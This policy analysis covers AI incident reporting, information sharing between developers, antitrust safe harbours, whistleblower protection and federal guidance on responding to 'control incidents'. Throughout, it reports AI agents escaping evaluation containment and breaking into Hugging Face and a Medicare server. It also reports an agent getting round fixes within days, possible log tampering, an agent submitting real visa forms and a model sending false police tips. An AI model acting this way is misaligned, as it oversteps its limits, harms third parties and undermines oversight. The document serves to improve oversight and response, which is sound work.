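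### Would GovAI's recommendations have helped?

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, argued in a brief published on 18 September that the existing rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that outsiders investigate them, or that other companies learn from them. The brief came out after the Hugging Face incident, so we would expect its seven recommendations to fit that case. The Medicare case is a fairer test of them, because the Australian government had not yet announced it when the brief came out.

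The first recommendation, to make near misses reportable, is the most likely to have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but whether it would have done so depends on the reporting deadline. The table assumes that each of OpenAI's three warnings would have started the countdown to that deadline.

| Warning | Report due with a 72-hour deadline | Report due with a 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | About 29 May | About 10 June |
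| 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. All three reports would have been due before then under a 72-hour deadline, but only the report on the May warning would have been due under California's 15-day deadline. That report would also have been due before the Medicare break-in under either deadline.

For a report to stop the agents, an official would have had to read it, understand it and call OpenAI, within three days in the case of the July warning. OpenAI would also have had to recognise the events as near misses, which staff who thought the run could safely continue might not have done. A legal duty to decide whether each event was reportable would probably have helped more inside the company, because someone more senior than the on-call staff would probably have made the decision.

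GovAI also wants the rules to cover training, evaluation and internal use. All the cases here arose in training or testing, so the gap is real. But this change would have made little difference on its own, because the state laws already cover many unreleased models and the Hugging Face break-in still fell below their threshold for harm. The change would matter most for events like those in May, some of which took place during training runs.

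The third proposal is for independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI voluntarily allowed one, which was useful, but the company helped set its scope. If the investigators had been free to ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, they might have learned of the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had documented by 12 August, while they were still working. Services Australia could then have heard about the break-in before the end of August. An investigation required by law would help most if someone other than the developer decided its scope.

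More reliable attribution, meaning a way to tell whose agent did something, would have saved Hugging Face some time. The company knew by 16 July that it was dealing with an AI agent, but didn't learn whose until 20 July. If the agents' traffic had carried a mark identifying OpenAI, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it noticed the agents. But agents trying to avoid their limits may lose or remove such a mark, and these agents sent some of their traffic through other companies' services. In the Medicare case, attribution would have made no difference because the agency didn't know there was anything to attribute.

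The fifth recommendation, to specify what data developers must keep, matters because developers may need old records to investigate an incident. OpenAI could document the Medicare break-in up to 54 days after it happened only because it still had the records. A company that deleted its transcripts after 30 days might never have discovered the break-in. The rule should also cover the quality of the records. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the time of each action and consider whether the agents had tampered with the logs. Developers could address both problems by storing timestamped copies where the agents can't reach them.

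It is harder to say whether a safe harbour, which would protect companies that report early and candidly, would have changed anything. OpenAI attributed the delay in Australia to wanting to finish its investigation, not to fear of the legal consequences. Google's reasons for waiting are unclear.

The last recommendation is that developers plan how to fix failures, that someone check whether they carry out the plan, and that the whole industry hear the lessons. OpenAI's fixes of 5 and 6 July lasted about two days. No outside body could have checked them that quickly, but the agents might have stayed contained if a rule had kept evaluations off until a second team had tried to break the fixes. The evidence for sharing lessons is stronger. News of the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to search its own past runs and find the Medicare case, and the same news could have given every other developer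 a reason to search theirs.

The seven mostly cover what developers owe to regulators and to each other, and none is a duty to tell the victim. The clearest failure in the Medicare case was that OpenAI knew an agent had entered a government server but took four weeks to tell the people who ran it. A rule requiring developers to notify, within 72 hours and through a monitored contact, any organisation whose systems their agents enter would have moved that notice from 10 September to about 15 August.

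## Why do companies hold back warnings, and what gets them to share?

A company that reports a danger in its own model has to pay lawyers and faces bad headlines and perhaps a lawsuit or a late launch. Most of the benefit goes to the public and to its rivals, which can look for the same flaw. In July 2026 OpenAI told a software maker about a flaw in its product within a day, but it later took about four weeks to tell Australia that an OpenAI agent had entered a government server. The second report exposed OpenAI to much more legal and reputational risk than the first, though other factors may also have contributed to the delay.

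### When silence pays

In an example with invented numbers, a developer finds a way past its model's filters that probably works on its rivals' models too. Warning them would cost the developer $10 million ($4 million in legal risk and $6 million in bad publicity), while everyone else would gain $100 million. If the developer says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the story comes out anyway and costs it $30 million, so the expected cost of silence is $3 million, which is less than the cost of a warning.

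| Rule | Expected cost of warning others | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $3 million | Silence |
| Legal protection for those who share | $6 million | $3 million | Silence |
| Legal protection, plus confidentiality that cuts the publicity cost to $1 million | $1 million | $3 million | Warning |
| A $1 million fine for concealment | $10 million | $3.1 million | Silence |
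| A $100 million fine for concealment | $10 million | $13 million | Warning |
| No fine, but a 40% chance of discovery | $10 million | $12 million | Warning |

California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation, which makes almost no difference here. The fine would have to exceed $70 million to change the developer's choice. Raising the chance of discovery above one in three would also change it, even with no fine, which is a good argument for audits and for protecting employees who speak up.

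Companies may also share warnings because they expect warnings in return. Suppose six developers each send one warning a year, and each warning costs its sender $10 million and is worth $3 million to each of the other five. Every developer then spends $10 million and receives $15 million in value. But a developer that only listened would receive the same $15 million without spending anything, so the arrangement works best as a club that can exclude members who never contribute.

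### The Frontier Model Forum's channel

The Frontier Model Forum runs such a club. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past its safeguards.
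- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be and what technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing evaluations. This gives the sender some protection against rivals using a warning to build a better product.

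The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for prompts about biology and hacking that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and was still working on that expansion in May.

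Outsiders can't check how well the channel works. The update gives no example specific enough to verify and no count of warnings, so readers can't tell how many the six members exchanged or whether one company sent nearly all of them. The Forum's page on the channel, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists only three public documents about it, all from before the break-ins of summer 2026. Publishing a quarterly count of warnings in each category, along with the typical time between discovering a problem and sharing it, would let the public judge the channel better without helping attackers.

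Membership is also narrow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that no start-ups belong, and neither does SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. A jailbreak that members have fixed may still work on a non-member's model.

### What companies promise in public

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. For sharing information with other companies and governments, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, each scored 90%, Amazon 75% and Google DeepMind 50%. Seven companies scored 25% or less, including OpenAI, which got 10% because its policy mentions working with government and industry but doesn't specify what it would share.

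These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do. A company could score 90% and never send a warning. OpenAI had signed the Forum's agreement despite its low score. Anthropic released a new version of its policy while the researchers were writing, so its score may be out of date.

Written promises are still useful because outsiders can see when a company weakens them. In February 2025, xAI (now SpaceXAI) committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. By August its policy said only that "we may notify" them.

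The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed material up to about October 2025 to see whether companies had promised to tell governments about dangerous models. It found a firm commitment only from Anthropic, which said it would notify a US government entity if a model needed more protection than its ASL-2 level provides. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim" to share information about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

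Chinese developers must legally report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, but the institute notes that this requirement isn't directly tied to catastrophic risks. Z.ai, one of these developers, told the institute that it also had a protocol for reaching the relevant government agencies within 24 hours.

California has since made some notices mandatory, but only for events that meet its narrow definition of an incident. The public still depends on what companies choose to share about everything else.

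### Is competition law a reason or an excuse?

Developers often blame competition law (antitrust law in the United States) when they hold back warnings. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by weighing the harms to competition against the benefits to it. Safety counts for little in that comparison. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

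Telling a rival that a certain prompt defeats its filters is very different from fixing prices or limiting output, and Just Security accepts that existing law presumably permits some such sharing. But a researcher who finds a flaw may need a lawyer's approval before contacting a competitor, and the lawyer's answer depends on the details. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made this harder in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration. A company can ask either agency for an opinion, but that often takes months.

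As Lawfare points out, the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter a cautious company. Enforcers have done little to change that perception. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on new guidance, according to ProMarket. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted to make sure AI companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported.

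There is weak evidence that fear of antitrust law affects companies' behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly ran a safety evaluation that covered only publicly released models. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may keep unreleased models out of such work. But companies also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from rivals, so antitrust concerns may not explain the limit.

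Distillation is a better test. A developer distils a rival's model by collecting large numbers of its answers and training a new model on them. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on an industrial scale, using accounts obtained by deception. Every victim would benefit commercially from stopping it, and a company that reports an attack isn't admitting that its own model is dangerous. Each victim may see only part of a campaign, so comparing suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of use could help.

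Even so, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified in 2026 that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about discussing how to identify distillation and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. This suggests that the legal fear is real, because the usual reasons for silence are weak here. But the companies also want Congress to give them legal protection, and saying they can't cooperate without it helps their case.

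A lawsuit has since given company lawyers another reason for caution. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products. The alleged harm was to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Dario Amodei had said that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and the complaint treats this as a sign that the companies knew the risk. If that argument succeeds, companies will be more reluctant even to ask what the law allows.

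The lawsuit concerns an alleged agreement to slow down, which is much closer to what antitrust law prohibits than a warning about a flaw is. Many critics of the companies have also focused on agreements to slow down. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them agree to limits on development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

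These criticisms are reasonable when a few leading companies want to agree on when to release products, but they are much weaker against a rule that would let an engineer share a dangerous prompt with a rival company as a warning.

### Liability, secrecy and attackers

A warning also creates evidence. If a company tells other developers about a flaw in March and the flaw injures someone in May, the victim's lawyer can use the March message to show that the company knew about the flaw. A company that never wrote anything down may be in a better legal position, even though it behaved worse.

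A company that warns a government agency also risks having the warning released, because the public can request many of the documents that federal agencies hold. The state laws exempt incident reports from such requests, but a voluntary warning about an AI model may be covered only by general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. A company can't be sure how an agency or court will apply those exemptions.

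Companies probably hold back some warnings more than others to protect trade secrets. Sharing a jailbreak reveals little about how a company trains its models, but rivals who hear that a new model can do a month's research on its own learn that the company has found a method that works. Members of the Forum are therefore likely to share jailbreaks more readily than capabilities of concern. The few examples in its February update are consistent with this, but too vague to confirm it.

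Details can also help attackers if they leak. If each recipient of a working jailbreak has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six recipients and 64% with fifty. The sender can reduce this risk by giving the full prompt only to those who need it to fix their models and sending everyone else a description.

### A proposed safe harbour

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in July, would create a safe harbour from antitrust claims. It would cover six kinds of risk, including theft or distillation by hostile countries, help with weapons, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system. Because the bill covers potential as well as actual outcomes of these kinds, companies could discuss a near miss that no state would require them to report.

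A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of what it did served another purpose. Recipients would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information. The protection for sharing would not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanging information about prices and costs.

The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department. The notices would be exempt from public-records requests. The department could go to court to stop a delay that seemed likely to increase the overall risk.

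The Just Security article makes a good case for passing a law rather than relying on guidance alone. Agencies can promise not to sue, but they can't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks, but Congress still passed a law in December 2015 to protect such sharing. The article's writers have an interest in the bill because their organisation advised its sponsors.

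Antitrust experts are more sceptical of exemptions. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel about agreements to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. That concern may soon be tested, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

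Congress could separate the bill's two parts. Protecting the exchange of warnings would carry little risk to competition. The sceptics worry most about letting companies coordinate delays, and if the two parts stay together, opposition to that one could defeat the whole bill.

Neither part of the bill would force anyone to share anything. In a release from Senator Schiff's office (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI argues that companies with legal protection would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Removing that excuse is probably the bill's main benefit. But the bill protects companies only against antitrust claims, so fear of other lawsuits and bad publicity would remain.

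### Aviation's near-miss system

American aviation has a well-tested way to reduce those fears. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what their clearance to approach allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn those at other airlines.

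The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. NASA's system works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes what went wrong. Their name and contact details go on a separate strip.
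2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person with questions. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA without naming the source.
3. NASA sends back the strip with a date stamp, as proof that the person filed a report, and keeps no copy of the name.
4. Analysts remove other identifying details and add many of the reports to a public database.

The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish anyone. It can still record a violation it learns of in another way, but it waives the fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the person filed a report within ten days, and they had no violation in the previous five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

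NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. Reporting is voluntary, so these totals don't measure how common a problem is, but they do show that many people will report their own mistakes when the arrangement protects them.

Copying the system for AI would be harder. There are thousands of flights a day, so removing a few details from a report makes the pilot hard to identify. But there are so few frontier developers that competitors could often guess which one had reported, say, a thousand agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board. It would help to accept reports from companies that use AI agents as well as those that build them, because thousands of companies may run the same model, much as many airlines fly the same aircraft.

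It is also unclear who could fill NASA's role. CAISSI has the expertise and can't fine anyone, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026. A developer might reasonably hesitate to confide in it. A non-profit or a research agency outside the department would be safer, if it had enough staff to read the reports.

### Cybersecurity's centres and labels

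Cybersecurity offers a model for sharing between organisations. Since the late 1990s, industries such as banking and electricity have run information sharing and analysis centres. A member that sees signs of an attack tells the centre, which can remove the member's name and warn the others. ProMarket reports plans for a similar centre for threats to AI security. The centre would cover critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

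Senders attach labels from a widely used scheme, the Traffic Light Protocol, to show how far a warning may travel:

| Label | Who may see the information | How a developer might use it for a new jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients | The full prompt, for the people who fix filters at other developers |
| Amber | The recipients' organisations and, where they need to know, their clients | Signs of the attack, for companies that host or build on the models |
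| Green | The wider professional community, but not the public | A general description, for security teams |
| Clear | Anyone | An account of the problem, once developers have fixed it |

The labels have no legal force by themselves, but a centre can exclude a member who ignores them.

A 2015 law lets American companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, points out that sharing information about AI threats has no equivalent protection. But the record since 2015 gives reason to expect only modest gains from such protection. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Legal protection can remove an obstacle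 to sharing, but people also need to find the information useful.

Companies also have to believe the protection will last. In June 2026, ArcaMax reported that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had helped delay a long-term renewal of the 2015 law.

### Can protection shield negligence?

A common objection to safe harbours is that a careless company could escape the consequences of its mistakes by reporting them. OpenAI let the evaluation continue after its alert of 27 June. Suppose it had first filed a protected report about the alert. If that report had later limited OpenAI's liability for the break-in, Hugging Face would have had good reason to complain.

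Supporters usually reply that the protection should cover the report, not the conduct it describes. A regulator couldn't use the report as evidence, but it could still act on what it learned from other sources. A safe harbour can also exclude recklessness, crimes and actual harm, as aviation's largely does, and it can lapse if the company doesn't fix the problem. Under those conditions, OpenAI's report would not have protected it from the consequences of the attack in July.

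The first of these replies is weaker for AI than for aviation. Radar, flight recorders and other crews can provide evidence about a pilot's mistake, but an AI developer often holds almost all the evidence about what its agents did. If investigators can't use the developer's report and the developer has deleted its logs, they may have no evidence left. A safe harbour for AI should therefore require companies to preserve their records and let investigators see them.

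Supporters also argue that a company punished for reporting will stop reporting, so the regulator will lose the evidence anyway. This is a strong argument for protecting reports of near misses, which outsiders rarely discover, but it is weak for serious harm, because victims often come forward and the law can compel a report. It would make sense to protect reports of near misses generously and give much less protection once someone has been hurt.

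### When employees give the warning

If a company stays silent, its employees may be the only people who can warn anyone. Even the possibility that one of them will speak up makes silence riskier for the company. In the invented example, if protecting whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 40%, the developer would do better to share the warning itself.

Stelling and colleagues also scored companies on how well their policies encouraged staff to speak up. Anthropic and G42 got 90%, Microsoft and xAI got 75%, and most of the others got 10% or less. OpenAI scored 25% because it had a whistleblower policy but didn't commit in its framework to protecting people from retaliation. Anthropic's policy let staff report breaches anonymously. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that could discourage current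 or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

Company policies give employees only weak protection, because the company can change them. California's SB 53 gives some employees legal protection by barring developers from punishing them for telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

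These rights cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who noticed agents breaking into another company's server might not qualify. The danger must also involve a possible catastrophe, so even a safety specialist could be unsure whether the law protected a warning about a smaller break-in. The law would fix most of this problem if it covered contractors and all employees, and protected warnings about unauthorised access to other people's systems.

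## How is a response organised after a warning?

A warning about an AI agent may come from an employee, another company or a victim. Whoever receives it has to work out what happened, stop the agent, tell the people at risk and decide when work can safely start again. Security teams have done similar work for decades after break-ins, usually by outsiders, but in the summer of 2026 the intruder was often the company's own agent.

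On 16 October three US agencies published guidance for such cases. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

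| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls on agents; 2. Staff and procedures that are ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checks that the monitors work and are secure |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
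| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties; 9. Notice to government; 10. Public information |

Several of the controls address what went wrong that summer. Developers should restrict agents to intended communication channels and route any network access through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible. They should also assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

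### What counts as a control incident

In a control incident, one or more agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker directed. These actions compromise the explicit or implicit limits the operator set on a task, or the measures that keep people in charge. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

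A cybersecurity incident is different because the computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble. One event can be both:

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Yes |
| An agent obeys an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page, and sends out customers' files | No, because an attacker directed it | Yes |
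| An agent breaks into another company's server while looking for a way to pass a test | Yes | Yes |
| An agent leaves a practice exercise and submits a form on a live website | Probably | Probably not |
| An agent finds an open route to the internet, but the run ends before it uses the route | Near miss | Probably not |

The fourth row is a real case. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. California, New York and Illinois would not require a report, but the case fits the federal definition of a control incident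 fairly well, since such an incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

The agencies have not been entirely consistent about what counts as a control incident. In a press release four days after the guidance, NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that disabled its own monitor and did nothing else would fit the guidance but arguably not the press release. Developers should follow the guidance because it is more precise and lets them catch the problem earlier.

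The repair depends on who, if anyone, instructed the agent. If an attacker did, the developer needs better defences against hidden instructions. If nobody did, the developer needs to examine how it trained and confined the agent. Responders often can't tell at first, so they should contain the agent before debating which case applies.

This definition is also new. At a NIST workshop on 14 May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories: attacks on AI systems, and incidents in which the development, use or malfunction of AI caused harm. An agent that escaped without causing harm would have fitted neither. The paper's examples of malfunction included made-up facts, flattery that feeds a user's delusions, and models that exploit flaws in how they are scored, but not an agent that breaks into another company. Five months later, after the summer's break-ins, the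 agencies had dropped harm as a requirement for control incidents.

### How serious is it?

The agencies ask each organisation to choose its own warning signs, criteria and severity scores. They mention two factors, what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, but leave discussion of severity scores to future work. Until developers share a scale, two of them could rate the same kind of escape differently, and an official comparing their reports would not know which event was worse.

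Another weakness of a score based mainly on impact is that nobody knows the impact early on. An agent that has just gained control of a server may not have harmed anyone yet, so it would get a low score when it is easiest to stop. Scoring what the agent could reach next would be more useful to the person on call.

That person also has to weigh the cost of stopping. Suppose pausing an evaluation costs $100,000 in lost time, a break-in at another company would cost $10 million, and a pause would certainly prevent it. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1%. Someone who calls a break-in "unlikely" may well mean a 5% chance, which is five times the threshold for pausing.

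Few people weigh the options well in the middle of the night, so it is better to decide how to respond beforehand. The agencies recommend a control policy that lists responses to defined scenarios, with systems that enforce it automatically. Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, advises companies to draw a decision tree in advance, showing what they can isolate without breaking their live services and the consequences of doing nothing. Under such a tree, a company might end a run immediately if an agent contacts an outside system, but only have a person review the run if the agent tries a blocked connection.

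### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Shutting down an agent can destroy the record of what it did. The agencies also want developers to discard each machine after one task, which gives agents fewer places to hide things but makes this loss more likely, because any records left on the machine are lost too. The developer therefore has to copy the logs elsewhere while the agent is still working. According to Hoefer, the agencies want these logs to resist tampering. They also want developers to reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report.

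A sensible order is to cut the agent's network connections, save the machine's memory and files, and only then end the run. This may not be enough if the agent has left a copy or instructions somewhere else. The agencies tell developers to map the ways an agent could persist, especially routes for copying the weights or running a model where nobody is watching.

Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in tests, because there is so much data to read. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports this and interprets the guidance as a warning against relying on AI alone. But in the sentence Johnson quotes, the guidance only calls for both people and AI systems to attack the controls before developers use them, and barely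 addresses who should do the daily monitoring.

Critics also object that after an incident OpenAI and Anthropic turn to a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established incident response firms. A serious incident needs both, because a response firm knows how to trace an intruder through a network and establish what it took, while a group like METR is better placed to explain why the agent acted as it did. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack helped explain the agent's behaviour but did not cover the extent of the breach.

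### Telling the people affected

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The complaint has considerable merit. One of the ten practices covers affected parties, and under a further point developers should open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Both are voluntary. The NSA recommends the document to network defenders as well, but only an agent's operator can put most of the controls in place. For example, a company that finds a stranger's agent on its server can't limit that agent's access to tools or read its instructions.

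Notice can also come late even when the developer acts reasonably. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, though most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. During the delay, the police had no reason to suspect that the tip came from a machine, and a false tip can waste officers' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

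Possible victims can also prepare. A self-assessment from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks whether a company's response plan covers a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to ask for, and what the company would owe its customers. Few companies would know whom to call unless developers published an emergency contact that someone monitors day and night. The assessment also asks what a company would do if its AI provider refused to handle material from the incident. This could happen because filters meant to stop hackers can also block someone investigating a hack.

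Nobody has settled how to divide the work among developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621, November 2026), the report of a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists this division of responsibilities among the areas for future work, along with monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. According to NIST's agenda, the workshop's panel on responsibilities for AI agents included a speaker from Hugging Face, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into the company.

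IR 8621 also calls for updates to NIST's standard guide to handling cybersecurity incidents, last revised in 2025. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, told the workshop that AI could be the target of an attack, a means of deceiving people, or a tool that helps attackers and defenders do more. The current guide doesn't assume that defenders use AI. Nelson asked which actual incidents would justify new advice, and there were many candidates by the end of the summer.

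### Telling the government

The agencies' guidance creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. The White House was already setting up another channel. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Hoefer, the Force told developers to report any incident with their models "immediately" and to repair the damage quickly. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

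No federal law specifically requires developers to make these reports, so the demand depends on the administration's influence over the companies. The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June showed that this influence is considerable.

A duty to report "immediately" also needs a starting point, as the state deadlines do. If it starts when the developer confirms a finding, Anthropic could have reported the Philadelphia tip two months after the event and still have been on time. A better starting point would be when a person has looked at an alert and thinks a control incident is more likely than not.

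The Force's remit is wider than the guidance's because it includes jailbreaks and attacks by outsiders. A developer may therefore have to classify one event under two federal schemes as well as the state laws. A single report to one office that counted for all the federal recipients would save time.

The choice of Michael may also make companies less candid. His department has quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and it buys AI from several developers. A company that wants a contract, or is in a dispute with the department, has a reason to report as little as it can. Companies would report more to a civilian office that doesn't buy AI. In early November, Hoefer said officials were still building the federal system for incident reporting, and by December Congress had not made its use compulsory.

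### Fixing the cause and starting again

Under the seventh practice, developers should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. Closing the known routes is not enough, because a capable agent will look for others, as OpenAI's short-lived fixes in July showed.

A better test is to have a skilled attacker try to get out. The most skilled attacker may be another AI agent, but if that agent succeeds, it has escaped too. The agencies allow AI systems to attack the controls only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems, and they leave fuller advice for later. A developer could build a copy of its test environment, with no physical connection to anything else, for the agent to attack. The copy would have to match the original closely, because one forgotten setting in the real environment could make the result worthless.

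According to Johnson, the guidance also asks executives to take a more personal part in decisions to pause or restart work, after hearing about the risks. This should help with restarting, because a team facing a deadline is badly placed to judge whether its own repair is good enough, and an executive who has to approve the restart will find it harder to claim later that they weren't told of the danger. The executive still depends on what the team reports, so someone who did not make the repair should test it.

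### A dangerous discovery in cryptography

Sometimes the warning concerns a discovery that others could misuse. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results that an internal Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography is a family of methods meant to protect data even against quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a new attack that uses a quantum algorithm to solve certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponentially.

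An attack like this can be a major advance in theory and still be useless in practice. For a problem of size n = 1,000, an exponential method might need 2ⁿ = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, while a quasi-polynomial one might need 2 to the power (log₂ n)², or about 2⁹⁹. That is far fewer, but still more than anyone could carry out.

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is dated November. The papers it assesses came out on the last day of that month, so the panel almost certainly saw the findings before the public did. It concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing data. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant methods. On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed the results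 and remained confident in its standards.

This was easier than responding to an escaped agent for several reasons. The proofs were written in Lean, so others could check them without having to trust Anthropic. Cryptographers already measure the severity of an attack by the work it needs, and NIST is clearly responsible for its own standards. Control incidents have no common severity scale yet, and no single office is in charge of them.

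The more worrying news that week was that US officials urged a faster switch to quantum-resistant methods because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat…* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers. That clarification was useful because anyone who had read that the lattice attack was harmless might otherwise have ignored the officials' advice.

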